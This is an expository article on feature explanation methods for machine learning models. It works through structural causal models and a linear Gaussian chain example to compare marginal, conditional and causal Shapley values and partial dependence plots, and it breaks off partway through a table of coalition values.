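# True to the model or true to the data: structural causal models and what feature explanations measure

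## The fitted model, the data distribution and the causal graph

A feature explanation is a set of numbers, one for each input, or feature, of a machine learning model, that measures how much each feature matters to the model's predictions. A bank might use one to tell a rejected applicant what counted against the application, and a biologist might use one to decide which genes to study next. Dozens of methods produce these explanations, and they often give conflicting results for the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations fell below 0.5. The paper traces many of these conflicts to mathematical choices that users rarely see. One such choice is how to handle correlated features.

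Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, built a simple example from the records of 25,535 people in a US health survey. They trained a linear model on four features (age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference) to predict whether a person would die within five years. The data also included body mass index (BMI), but they left it out of the model. They then computed two explanations covering all five features. One gave BMI no importance, while the other gave it some and gave the remaining features relatively less.

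Whether BMI matters to this model depends on what "matters" means. The model has no BMI term, so changing a person's recorded BMI cannot change the prediction. But BMI tends to rise with waist circumference, which the model does use, so knowing a person's BMI helps in guessing what the model will predict. A doctor might instead want to know whether patients who lowered their BMI would live longer, or would at least get a more favorable prediction because their waists shrank too. That depends on what causes what in the body, which cannot be determined from either the model or the survey data.

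Chen and colleagues call an explanation true to the model if it reflects the behaviour of the particular model, and true to the data if it reflects the correlations in the data. An explanation that is true to the model assigns zero to any feature the fitted function does not depend on, a requirement called sensitivity or the dummy property. Anyone explaining a model has to choose between the two aims when features are correlated, but not when they are independent. The consequences of this choice are easiest to see in cases where every quantity has an exact value, which structural causal models provide.

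### Structural causal models

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of equations, one per variable. Each equation computes its variable from the variable's direct causes and a noise term, a random quantity that stands for everything the model leaves out. The noise terms are independent of one another. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) suggests thinking of an SCM as a computer program that draws the noise terms, evaluates the equations in order, and outputs one random individual. Running the program many times produces a population. The causal graph of the SCM has one node per variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting point.

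Having the program, rather than only a table of its output, lets one edit its equations. An intervention on a variable X, written do(X=x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves all the other equations unchanged. In the graph, this removes the arrows into X and keeps the arrows out of X. Conditioning on X=x instead leaves the program unchanged and selects only the individuals for whom X happened to equal x.

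The textbook's example is an invented population in which half the people exercise. Nobody who exercises is overweight or has heart disease. Among the others, one in three is overweight and, independently, one in three has heart disease. The overall rate of heart disease is therefore 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. Among overweight people it is 1/3, because none of them exercise. Replacing the equation for weight with a constant that makes everybody overweight leaves exercise habits unchanged. Weight does not appear in the equation for heart disease, so the rate is 1/6 again. Learning that someone is overweight therefore doubles their estimated risk of heart disease, even though making them overweight would not change it.

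Exercise is a common cause of both variables here, and the resulting difference between observing a variable and setting it is called confounding. The difference disappears in a second invented population, where weight affects exercise. One person in three is overweight, only overweight people exercise, half of them do, and exercise again prevents heart disease. The rate of heart disease among overweight people is then 1/6, and it is also 1/6 if an intervention makes everybody overweight. The rates match because no arrow enters weight in this version, so the intervention removes no arrows from the graph.

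The same holds for continuous variables. Let Z be a standard normal variable, and let A = Z + U_A and B = Z + U_B, where the noise terms U_A and U_B are also standard normal. When we observe A=a, we expect half of that value to come from Z, so E[B | A=a] = a/2. Setting A to a gives no information about Z, so E[B | do(A=a)] = 0.

### Reading independence from the graph

Even without its equations, a causal graph implies that some variables are independent once others are known. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026) explain this with three small graphs in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*.

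In a chain, C → M → E, the cause C affects E only through the mediator M. C and E are correlated, but once M is known, C gives no further information about E. In a fork, E₁ ← C → E₂, the two effects are correlated because they share a cause, and the correlation vanishes given C. In a collider, C₁ → E ← C₂, the two causes are independent but become dependent once their common effect is known. Ambuehl and colleagues give the example of a university that admits students who have either academic ability or wealthy parents. If ability and parental wealth are unrelated in the population, a wealthy background is evidence of lower ability among the university's students, since a wealthy student may have been admitted for wealth alone.

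For larger graphs, Judea Pearl's work on causality supplies a general rule called d-separation. A path between two variables can follow arrows in either direction. A set of known variables blocks a path if one of them is the middle of a chain or fork on the path, or if the path contains a collider and neither the collider nor anything downstream of it is known. If the set blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given the set. *Causality and Semantic Separation* (2026) states that this holds for every probability distribution compatible with the graph, whatever the equations are.

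Inferring the graph from the data is harder. A chain, the same chain with both arrows reversed, and a fork with the same middle variable all imply the same independences. Ambuehl and colleagues call such graphs Markov equivalent. They imply different effects of interventions, but no amount of observational data can distinguish them. A collider implies different independences, so an analyst can at least rule it in or out.

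### Conditioning in a Gaussian model

A linear Gaussian SCM has linear equations and normally distributed noise. Its variables then have a joint normal distribution, which their means and covariances determine completely. This makes conditioning a matter of matrix arithmetic. Split the variables into a group A that is unknown and a group B with known values b. Write μ_A and μ_B for the means, Σ_AA and Σ_BB for the covariances within each group, and Σ_AB for the covariances between the groups (Σ_BA is the same matrix transposed). Given B=b, the group A is again normal, with

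mean: μ_A + Σ_AB Σ_BB⁻¹ (b − μ_B)

covariance: Σ_AA − Σ_AB Σ_BB⁻¹ Σ_BA

The mean shifts in proportion to how far the known values are from their averages. The covariance shrinks by an amount that depends only on which variables are known, not on their values.

The collider is a good test of the formula. Let E = C₁ + C₂ + U, where C₁, C₂ and U are independent standard normal variables. E has variance 3 and covariance 1 with each of the causes, C₁ and C₂. Given E, each cause has variance 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, and the covariance between them is 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. Conditioning on E therefore gives the two independent causes a correlation of −0.5.

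### The chain example

Four variables in a row are enough to separate what a model uses from what its inputs reveal:

- X₁ = U₁
- X₂ = X₁ + U₂
- X₃ = X₂ + U₃
- Y = X₃ + U_Y

The graph is X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → Y, where X₁, X₂ and X₃ are features and Y is the target. X₁ is a noise term, and each later variable is the previous one plus its own noise term. The four noise terms are independent and standard normal, so the covariance of any two variables is the number of noise terms they share.

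| | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| X₃ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Y | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The variances on the diagonal are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and all the means are zero. The correlation with Y is 0.5 for X₁, about 0.71 for X₂ and about 0.87 for X₃.

Conditional expectations follow from the table. Given X₁=x₁, the expected value of both X₂ and X₃ is x₁, because the noise added later in the chain averages to zero. Expectations conditioned on a later variable shrink towards zero, because part of any large value is probably noise. Given X₃=x₃, the expected value of X₂ is (2/3)x₃ and that of X₁ is (1/3)x₃. Given both X₁=x₁ and X₃=x₃, X₂ has expected value (x₁ + x₃)/2 and variance 1/2.

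The best predictor of Y from the three features is x₃ alone, because X₃ blocks every path from X₁ and X₂ to Y in the graph. This predictor has the lowest possible mean squared error, 1, which is the variance of U_Y.

The model to explain is deliberately a different one, f = 0.5·x₂ + 0.5·x₃. The idea of altering a good model comes from Molnar, König and colleagues (2020). In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, they fitted a linear model to data from a linear Gaussian SCM and then changed its coefficients so that it used X₂ as well as X₃. In the chain, the alteration slightly reduces accuracy. The prediction error becomes 0.5·U₃ + U_Y, which has a mean square of 1.25.

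The alteration provides a feature for each kind of case. The model uses X₃, which has information about Y that no other feature has. It also uses X₂, although X₂ adds nothing about Y once X₃ is known. It does not use X₁, although knowing X₁ alone cuts the variance of Y from 4 to 3.

X₁ plays the role of BMI in this example, and the equations determine exactly how it matters. Changing only the input x₁ to f does not change the output. Among individuals whose X₁ is one unit higher, however, the average prediction is one unit higher, because their X₂ and X₃ are higher too. Raising X₁ by one unit in the world, with do(X₁=x₁+1), would also raise the average prediction by one unit, and would raise Y as well.

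The last two answers agree only because of the direction of the arrows. Suppose instead that X₃ comes first, with variance 3, that X₂ is (2/3)X₃ plus noise of variance 2/3, and that X₁ is X₂/2 plus noise of variance 1/2. This reversed chain gives the features the same variances and covariances as before. The model and the data are unchanged, and so is the correlation between X₁ and the prediction. But an intervention on X₁ now has no effect on the other features or the prediction. Identifying what f uses requires only f. Determining what X₁ reveals about the prediction also requires the joint distribution of the features, and determining what an intervention on X₁ would do requires the graph as well.

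### Shapley values and the value function

Many feature explanations rest on an idea from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Suppose that for every subset S of the players, called a coalition, we know the payoff v(S) that S would have earned alone. With n players, the Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

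where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is what i adds by joining S. The first is a weight, and it has a simple reading: if the players arrive one at a time in random order, it is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. With three players there are six orders. Player 1 comes first in two of them and last in two, and arrives directly after player 2 alone, or after player 3 alone, in one each. So

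φ₁ = (1/3)[v({1}) − v(∅)] + (1/6)[v({1,2}) − v({2})] + (1/6)[v({1,3}) − v({3})] + (1/3)[v({1,2,3}) − v({2,3})]

and likewise for players 2 and 3.

The formula is attractive because it is the only one that satisfies four conditions. The shares add up to the total. Players who contribute equally to every coalition get equal shares, and a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets zero. A player's shares in two separate games add up to that player's share in the combined game.

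Shapley-based explanation of a prediction f(x) treats the features as players and divides the difference between f(x) and the average prediction among them. The full coalition has the value f(x) and the empty one has the value E[f(X)]. Coalitions in between need a rule for what the model is taken to output when only some features are known, because a function such as f = 0.5·x₂ + 0.5·x₃ cannot be evaluated from x₃ alone. This rule is called the value function, and Sarpong and Commey consider it often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based explanation.

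The four conditions do not help to choose the value function v. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, points out that they are conditions on v, not on the model f. A feature that f ignores gets zero only if it also adds nothing to v, which depends on how v is defined.

Three value functions matter for what follows.

- The marginal expectation, which Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend as the right way to drop a feature, fixes the known features at their values and averages the prediction over the others, drawn from their usual joint distribution.
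- The conditional expectation, which Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, set out to approximate more accurately, draws the other features from their distribution given the known ones: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].
- The causal expectation, which Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, introduced for this purpose, draws the other features from the distribution that would follow an intervention on the real-world features: v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)].

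Two coalitions in the chain example are enough to distinguish the marginal, conditional and causal expectations. If only x₁ is known, the marginal expectation is 0, because X₂ and X₃ keep their usual averages. The conditional and causal expectations are both x₁. If only x₃ is known, the marginal expectation is 0.5·x₃, and so is the causal expectation, because setting X₃ has no effect on X₂, which lies upstream. The conditional expectation is larger, (5/6)x₃, because a high X₃ is evidence of a high X₂.

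### What "interventional" means in the literature

The word "interventional" causes a lot of confusion because different authors use it for different value functions. Chen and colleagues use it for the marginal expectation, which they write with a do. The rationale comes from Janzing and colleagues, who distinguish an object's true features from the numbers plugged into the algorithm and consider interventions only on the numbers. Changing the input x₁ does not change the input x₂, even if X₁ affects X₂ in the world. The remaining inputs therefore keep their usual joint distribution, and the expected result of the intervention is the marginal expectation. Heskes and colleagues wanted to intervene on the features in the world, and chose the word "causal" because "interventional" was already in use.

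Papers from 2026 still use "interventional" in two senses. Sarpong and Commey list the "marginal (interventional)" value. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) likewise defines the interventional value function, which it calls the most common one, by the marginal expectation. But in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026), the "interventional value function" is E[Y | do(S=x_S)], computed on a causal graph of the real variables. The two definitions agree if no feature depends on any other. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) accordingly describes the marginal version as an intervention under a causal graph with no feature dependencies.

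*cc-Shapley* (2026) explains another difference between the formula containing Y and the causal expectation. Do-Shapley values concern the real target Y, while the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues concern the model's output f(X). In the chain example, raising X₃ by one unit in the world raises Y by one unit but the prediction by only half a unit.

Papers are also inconsistent about how to draw the unknown features. Janzing and colleagues define the marginal expectation by drawing them jointly, which preserves their dependence on one another. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes "interventional" SHAP as averaging each missing feature over its own distribution separately, as if all of them were independent. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* treats this as a separate variant and gives it the unhelpful name "joint-marginal". The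 difference has no effect for a linear model such as f, but it would for a model that multiplied x₂ by x₃. With neither feature known, joint draws would give that model an average prediction of 2, the covariance of X₂ and X₃, while separate draws would give 0.

The term "observational" causes less confusion because it normally means the conditional expectation. The terms "marginal Shapley values" and "conditional Shapley values" are also common now, according to *shapr* (2025), a paper on a software package that computes the conditional kind. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, defined the value function as the conditional expectation. According to Janzing and colleagues, they then approximated it with the marginal expectation because the conditional one was difficult to compute. The name "SHAP value" therefore doesn't show which of the two a paper's software calculated,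 and readers have to check.

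## What a model uses: changing its inputs one at a time

One can test whether a program uses an input by changing only that input and seeing whether the output changes. Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, illustrate this with an imaginary moving company that screens job applicants with a classifier. Its inputs include gender and lifting ability, which both correlate with the hiring decisions. The classifier approves 20% of the women. When an analyst replaces each woman's gender with a random value, the number of women approved does not change. Doing the same with lifting ability raises women's hiring by 20%. The classifier therefore uses lifting ability and not gender, which the correlations alone would not have revealed. The distinction matters legally because a company accused of discrimination might defend a lifting requirement as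 a business necessity.

The random values come from the input's own distribution, independently of everything else about the applicant. This breaks the correlation between the changed input and the other inputs, so any change in the output must come from the changed input.

### Partial dependence plots

Statisticians were already using a graph based on the same idea. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, proposed the partial dependence plot, which shows how a model's average prediction varies with one feature. To find the height of the plot at xⱼ, one overwrites feature j with xⱼ in every row of the data, runs the model on the altered rows and averages the predictions. As a formula,

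PDⱼ(xⱼ) = E[f(xⱼ, X₋ⱼ)]

where X₋ⱼ stands for all the other features, drawn from their usual joint distribution. This is the marginal expectation when only feature j is known.

In the chain example, the model is f = 0.5·x₂ + 0.5·x₃ and every feature has mean zero. Overwriting x₁ changes no prediction, so its plot is a flat line at 0. Overwriting x₂ gives 0.5·x₂ + 0.5·E[X₃] = 0.5·x₂, and overwriting x₃ gives 0.5·x₃. The slopes are 0, 0.5 and 0.5, which are the model's coefficients.

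Friedman also considered averaging only over cases in which feature j has the value xⱼ, which gives the conditional expectation. He preferred the marginal version because the conditional one also reflects associations between feature j and the others. In the chain, the conditional version would give x₁ a slope of 1. Friedman's test case was a function that adds a part depending only on xⱼ to a part depending only on the remaining features. The partial dependence plot reproduces the first part, up to a constant, however strongly the features correlate. Conditional averaging is guaranteed to do so only if feature j is independent of the others.

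A flat plot does not prove that a model ignores a feature, though. If the model for the chain were x₂·x₃ instead, its partial dependence on x₂ would be x₂·E[X₃] = 0 for every value of x₂, and the plot for x₃ would also be flat, even though the output depends on both features. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) gives the general rule for a function split into a constant, a term for each single feature, and terms for interactions between features. The plot for one feature shows the constant plus that feature's own term and leaves out the interactions.

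Datta and colleagues ran into a similar problem. If a classifier approves only people who are both old and rich, changing age alone or income alone never changes the decision for someone young and poor. The team trained a classifier on census-style data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, and for more than half of the 19,537 people they examined, no single input had any influence on the outcome.

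Datta and colleagues solved this by redrawing whole sets of inputs at once, from the joint distribution of the set, and using the Shapley value to average what each input adds to the different sets. For an individual prediction, this gives exactly the marginal Shapley value. Their method measures how much the output changes when a set of inputs is random, while the marginal expectation is the average output when everything outside the set is random. The results match because the Shapley weights are the same whether inputs are made random or held fixed one at a time.

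### The two-layer graph

SHAP appeared a year later. Janzing and colleagues argued in four steps that its value function should have been the marginal expectation and not the conditional one:

1. Explaining a prediction means finding out how far each input is responsible for the gap between f(x) and the average prediction. This is a question about what causes the output.
2. The inputs of an algorithm cause its output. This is true whatever causes what in the world, and even if the target is a cause of the features, as a disease is a cause of its symptoms.
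3. Setting some inputs by hand does not affect the remaining inputs, which keep their usual joint distribution.
4. To drop a feature, one should therefore average over that joint distribution, without conditioning on the features one keeps.

A graph with two layers makes the second and third steps precise. The upper layer contains the real features of a person, X̃₁ to X̃ₙ, which may affect one another or share causes. The lower layer contains the numbers the algorithm receives as inputs, X₁ to Xₙ. An arrow runs from each real feature to the matching input, and from each input to the output, but no arrow runs from one input to another. In normal use, each input is a copy of the real feature, so the two layers hold the same values and are easy to confuse.

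An intervention on X₁ cuts the arrow from X̃₁ to X₁ and puts a chosen number in its place, as if a clerk had typed a different waist measurement into a form. The patient's actual waist stays the same, and so does everything else on the form. For any set S of inputs set by hand, this gives

E[output | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

where X_rest stands for the remaining inputs. The right-hand side is the marginal expectation. Computing it takes no knowledge of the arrows in the upper layer, so the chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ and the reversed chain of the previous section give the same answer.

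Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, started from partial dependence and noticed that its formula has the same form as Pearl's back-door adjustment, a standard method for estimating the effect of an intervention from observational data. The adjustment works if none of the other features is an effect of the feature being changed, and if together they block every path to the outcome that starts with an arrow into that feature. The lower layer meets both conditions by construction, but the real world often doesn't. In the chain, X₂ and X₃ are effects of X₁, so the flat plot for x₁ is correct about the model but would be wrong about what raising X₁ does to Y. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) accordingly classifies what a partial dependence plot shows as a natural direct effect, which excludes any effect that reaches the prediction through other features.

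Once the layers are separate, it is hard to deny that inputs cause outputs or that changing one input leaves the others unchanged. Only the argument's first step, which treats explaining an output as finding its causes, is open to dispute. The argument doesn't address the question of someone who wants to know what they can infer about the prediction from a patient's BMI.

### Credit for an unused input

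Janzing and colleagues use a very small example to show what goes wrong under conditioning. The function is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so x₂ is irrelevant. Both features are binary and always equal, and (0, 0) and (1, 1) each have probability 1/2. The value functions are as follows.

| Known inputs | Conditional expectation | Marginal expectation |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ | x₁ | x₁ |
| x₂ | x₂ | 1/2 |
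| both | x₁ | x₁ |

The two columns differ only when x₂ alone is known. With conditioning, we can infer x₁ from x₂, and therefore the prediction, but with the marginal expectation x₂ tells us nothing about the prediction because x₁ keeps its usual average.

With two features, x₂ arrives first in half of the orders and second in the other half. Its conditional Shapley value is

φ₂ = (1/2)(x₂ − 1/2) + (1/2)(x₁ − x₁) = x₁/2 − 1/4

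where the last step uses x₁ = x₂. If both features are 1, the prediction is 1/2 above average, and each feature gets 1/4 of credit. The marginal Shapley value of x₂ is (1/2)(1/2 − 1/2) + (1/2)(x₁ − x₁) = 0, and x₁ gets the full 1/2.

Conditional Shapley values therefore fail sensitivity, because they can be non-zero for a feature the function does not depend on. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020), first circulated in 2019, had already shown this, as Janzing and colleagues acknowledge. In one of its examples, the function is y², and a second feature x takes an unusual value exactly when y does. At that point the prediction is about 22.5 above average, and the conditional Shapley value of x is half of that difference.

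They were particularly worried about fairness audits, where an auditor could wrongly conclude that a model uses a feature its developers had deliberately left out. They also trained a linear model on the records of diabetes patients. The model used only three of its ten features, but conditioning also gave credit to the other seven. This result is less clear-cut than the binary example because they conditioned on the rows of a data set of only 442 patients, and very few patients share any given value.

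None of this contradicts Shapley's conditions, which apply to the game v and not to the model f. In the binary example, x₂ adds x₂ − 1/2 to the empty coalition, so it is not a dummy player in the conditional game and need not get zero. The two requirements coincide under the marginal expectation, because fixing an input that f ignores never changes the average of f, so the input adds nothing to any coalition. Chen and colleagues note that the requirement on f is a separate axiom, which Sundararajan and Najmi proposed.

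Rozenfeld explains the extra credit causally. When x₂ is added first, conditioning credits it with x₂ − 1/2, which would be right if X₂ caused X₁. When x₁ is added first, x₂ gets no credit, which would be right if X₁ caused X₂. The conditional Shapley value averages the two credits, although the causal assumptions behind them are incompatible. Rozenfeld concludes that the method mistakes correlation for causation and that nobody should use it on correlated features. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion follows only if the value is read as a causal effect. It can also be read as a measure of what x₂ reveals about the prediction, and that reading implies nothing about which variable causes the other.

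The marginal value also has a drawback. Computing the average prediction with x₂ = 1 and x₁ unknown requires evaluating f at (0, 1), a combination that never occurs. This does no harm here because f is given by a formula, but a model fitted to data may behave erratically on such inputs. The function g(x₁, x₂) = x₂ makes the same prediction as f for everybody in this population, yet its marginal values are the reverse, with all the credit on x₂. The two functions differ only on combinations that never occur. Knowing about this difference is useful when debugging a program.

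### Marginal Shapley values in the chain example

For a linear model the marginal Shapley value has a simple form. Let f(x) = β₀ + Σ βⱼxⱼ, and let μⱼ be the mean of feature j. The marginal expectation keeps βⱼxⱼ for each known feature and replaces it with βⱼμⱼ for each unknown one. Adding feature i to a coalition therefore always changes the value by the same amount, whichever features are already in it, and the average over all orders is that amount:

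φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

This is the feature's coefficient times its deviation from the mean. Consider an individual in the chain with x = (1, 2, 3). The prediction is 0.5·2 + 0.5·3 = 2.5, and the average prediction is 0. The marginal Shapley values are

- φ₁ = 0·1 = 0
- φ₂ = 0.5·2 = 1
- φ₃ = 0.5·3 = 1.5

and they add up to 2.5. None of the correlations between the features enters the calculation. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) draws the same contrast for linear models in general: a zero coefficient makes the marginal value vanish, but makes the conditional value vanish only if the feature is independent of the others.

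The credit a feature gets still depends on the data through the feature's mean. If x₂ were 0, its average, it would get no credit for that individual even though the model uses it. Sundararajan and Najmi thought this kind of dependence could be a defect. In their example, f = x₁ + x₂, and the features are independent and each equal to 1 or 2. X₁ equals 2 with probability p, and X₂ equals 2 with probability q. At the input (2, 2), the features get 1 − p and 1 − q, although f treats them identically. Janzing and colleagues reply that the credits should depend on these probabilities, because the question is why the output differs from its average, and a rarer value accounts for more of the difference.

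Shapley values also detect the interaction that partial dependence misses. For the model x₂·x₃ at the same individual, the output is 6 and the average output is 2, which is the covariance of X₂ and X₃. When only one of the two features is known, the marginal expectation drops from 2 to 0, because fixing one input breaks its correlation with the other. So φ₂ = (1/2)(0 − 2) + (1/2)(6 − 0) = 2. The same calculation gives φ₃ = 2, and x₁ gets 0.

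### Experiments with a built-in answer

Janzing and colleagues also compared the two value functions numerically. They used linear models because these offer an obvious reference. The difference between a linear model's prediction and the model's average prediction is the sum of the terms βⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ). They took each term as the true contribution of its feature and measured the error of each Shapley value as its difference from that term.

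The first experiment used three normally distributed features with mean zero and a random covariance matrix. One coefficient was set to zero and the others were drawn at random. This was repeated 1,000 times, using a sample of 1,000 points to estimate the expectations. A second experiment had ten features, three of them with zero coefficients. The marginal values were closer to the reference in both experiments. They were most precise for the unused features, as expected, because the estimation error comes from the sample means and a coefficient of zero cancels it.

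The third experiment used a public data set on human activity recognition, with 561 features derived from smartphones and 10,299 rows. In each of 1,000 runs, they picked four features at random and trained a linear model to predict one of them from the other three. The model did not need to be accurate, but its coefficients had to be known. The features tend to be correlated because what a person is doing affects all of them. The true conditional distribution was unknown, so they approximated it by giving more weight to rows similar to the one they were explaining, a method from Aas and colleagues. The marginal values again had smaller errors. Part of the conditional error may come from this approximation rather than from the definition.

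There is an obvious objection to all three experiments. The reference, coefficient times deviation, is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model. Marginal values could miss it only through estimation error, while conditional values were bound to miss it whenever the features correlated. One can even work out by how much. For two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, Rozenfeld gives the conditional Shapley value of the first as

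φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

The "error" is just the second term. If Janzing and colleagues had chosen the conditional value as their reference, the same runs would have attributed the error to the marginal value. The experiments illustrate how much the two definitions differ on correlated data, but they are not evidence for either.

The best reply is that one can derive the reference without saying anything about unknown features. Suppose an attribution method has to meet three conditions:

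- An input that the function ignores gets zero.
- The contributions add up to f(x) − E[f(X)].
- The contributions for a sum of functions are the sums of the contributions for each function.

A linear model is a constant plus functions of the form βⱼxⱼ. For each function, the first condition gives every feature except j zero, so the second gives feature j all of βⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ). By the third condition, the attributions for the whole model are the sums of these. Coefficient times deviation is therefore the only attribution that satisfies all three conditions, and the derivation doesn't use coalitions or averaging.

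Sundararajan and Najmi prove something similar for non-linear functions. They replace the unknown features with the values of a fixed comparison point, called a baseline, and show that the resulting Shapley values are the only ones that satisfy a list of conditions on f itself, including sensitivity. Averaging these values over baselines drawn at random from the data gives marginal Shapley values, which still satisfy sensitivity.

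Conditional Shapley values meet the second and third of the conditions above as long as the set of features stays fixed, so the experiments rely on the assumption of sensitivity. This assumption is weaker than the marginal expectation, and it has an independent justification if the aim is to find what causes the output, since an input that f ignores cannot be a cause. That justification does not apply to other aims. Chen and colleagues think sensitivity is not necessarily useful when researchers care about the biology behind the data rather than one particular model of it. The reply is also most convincing for models without interactions. In x₂·x₃, no part of the output belongs to one feature alone, and splitting the credit equally is a fairness convention from Shapley.

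### Current practice

The argument has greatly influenced software. Janzing and colleagues reported in 2019 that SHAP's component for tree models had already changed to match their view. In *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) describe the marginal value function as dominant in recent work. They add that SHAP's creators later adopted it for its causal interpretation and that the most widely used open-source packages compute it.

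Researchers disagree, however. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) states that the conditional kind "has become standard" in the field and does not consider the marginal kind. Sarpong and Commey list both recommendations. Janzing and colleagues favor the marginal expectation for almost every use, while Aas and colleagues advise against it in risk management because it evaluates the model at points that never occur in real data and can give implausibly large credit to highly correlated features.

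## What the data imply about a feature: keeping inputs realistic

Suppose we know that X₃ = 3 for somebody in the chain example and have to guess what the model f = 0.5·x₂ + 0.5·x₃ will predict for them. The second term is 1.5, but the first depends on X₂, which we don't know. The marginal expectation uses the population average of X₂, which is 0, and so gives 1.5. But people with X₃ = 3 have an average X₂ of 2, so the conditional expectation, 0.5·2 + 1.5 = 2.5, is a better guess.

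It is the best guess in a precise sense. If we guess c for everybody who shares the known values x_S, our mean squared error is

E[(f(X) − c)² | x_S] = Var(f(X) | x_S) + (E[f(X) | x_S] − c)²

The first term does not depend on c, and the second is zero only if c is the conditional expectation. Given X₃ = 3, the variance of X₂ is 2/3, so a guess of 2.5 has a mean squared error of 0.25·(2/3) = 1/6, while a guess of 1.5 has an error of 7/6. We can therefore also estimate the conditional expectation by training a second model to predict f(x) from the known features alone, as *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* does.

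The conditional expectation also keeps the inputs realistic. It averages only over values of X₂ that occur together with X₃ = 3, so it never evaluates the model on a combination such as X₂ = −3 and X₃ = 3.

### From SHAP to the data manifold

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, wanted to know what a model would output if some of its inputs were missing. Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so Lundberg and Lee used the expected output given the known inputs, E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. They introduced feature independence only as an optional assumption to simplify the computation. If the model is also linear, one can replace each unknown feature with its mean. They gave little argument for conditioning, and they took the value function as given when proving that Shapley values are the only credits with certain desirable properties.

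Aas and colleagues argued in 2019 that the value of a coalition should be close to f(x) when we know only the features in the coalition, and that the conditional expectation is the closest under squared error. They allow that another summary, such as the conditional median, might also be appropriate. In simulations with correlations of up to 0.98, they found that assuming the features are independent can give very inaccurate Shapley values, even for a linear model. But they measured accuracy against the conditional values, so their simulations favor those values by design, just as the simulations of Janzing and colleagues favor the alternative.

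*Explaining by Removing* (2020) gives a more formal argument, which treats the model's output as an estimate of the target Y. If f(x) is the expected value of Y given all the features, the laws of probability determine the expected value given only some of them. Someone who expects Y to be 0.5·x₂ + 0.5·x₃, and who knows that X₂ averages 2 when X₃ = 3, must expect Y to be 2.5 when X₃ = 3, not 1.5, to be consistent. This argument is convincing if f represents someone's beliefs about Y. But Janzing and colleagues treat f as a device whose inputs we can set by hand, and it is not a contradiction for such a device to output 1.5 on average when X₂ varies freely.

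*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) makes the most extensive case for conditioning. The data manifold is the part of the input space where real data lie. When features are closely linked, many functions agree everywhere on the manifold but disagree elsewhere. Conditional Shapley values are the same for all of these functions, while marginal ones differ. The functions f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ and g(x₁, x₂) = x₂ from the previous section are such a pair when x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the population. Frye and colleagues consider it an advantage to explain both in the same way, because f and g give the same output for every real person.

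They showed why this might matter by training a neural network on census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, then fine-tuning it with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the old one on 98.5% of the data. Its marginal Shapley value for sex, averaged over the data set, was zero, while the conditional values were similar for both networks. An auditor who looked only at the marginal values might conclude that the developers had removed a bias, although hardly any predictions had changed. However, the auditor cannot determine from the conditional values whether a network uses the column for sex.

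Frye and colleagues also considered what happens as a model becomes more accurate. If f(x) is the true probability of a label given all the features, the conditional expectation given x_S is the true probability given x_S. The Shapley values then describe how well the features predict the label itself. They checked this on a survey of drug use, using a random forest to predict whether people had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no features. They trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the features and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results agreed with the conditional Shapley values of the first forest.

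### How X₁ earns credit in the chain example

As before, the expected prediction is x₁ if only X₁ is known and (5/6)x₃ if only X₃ is known. If only X₂ is known, the expected value of X₃ and the expected prediction are both x₂. The slopes for X₁, X₂ and X₃ are therefore 1, 1 and 5/6, compared with 0, 0.5 and 0.5 in the partial dependence plots. X₁ has a steeper slope than X₃, even though the model ignores X₁.

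For the individual x = (1, 2, 3), the coalitions have the following values.

| Known features | Expected X₂ | Expected X₃ | Expected prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x₃ | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| x₁, x₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x₁, x₃ | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
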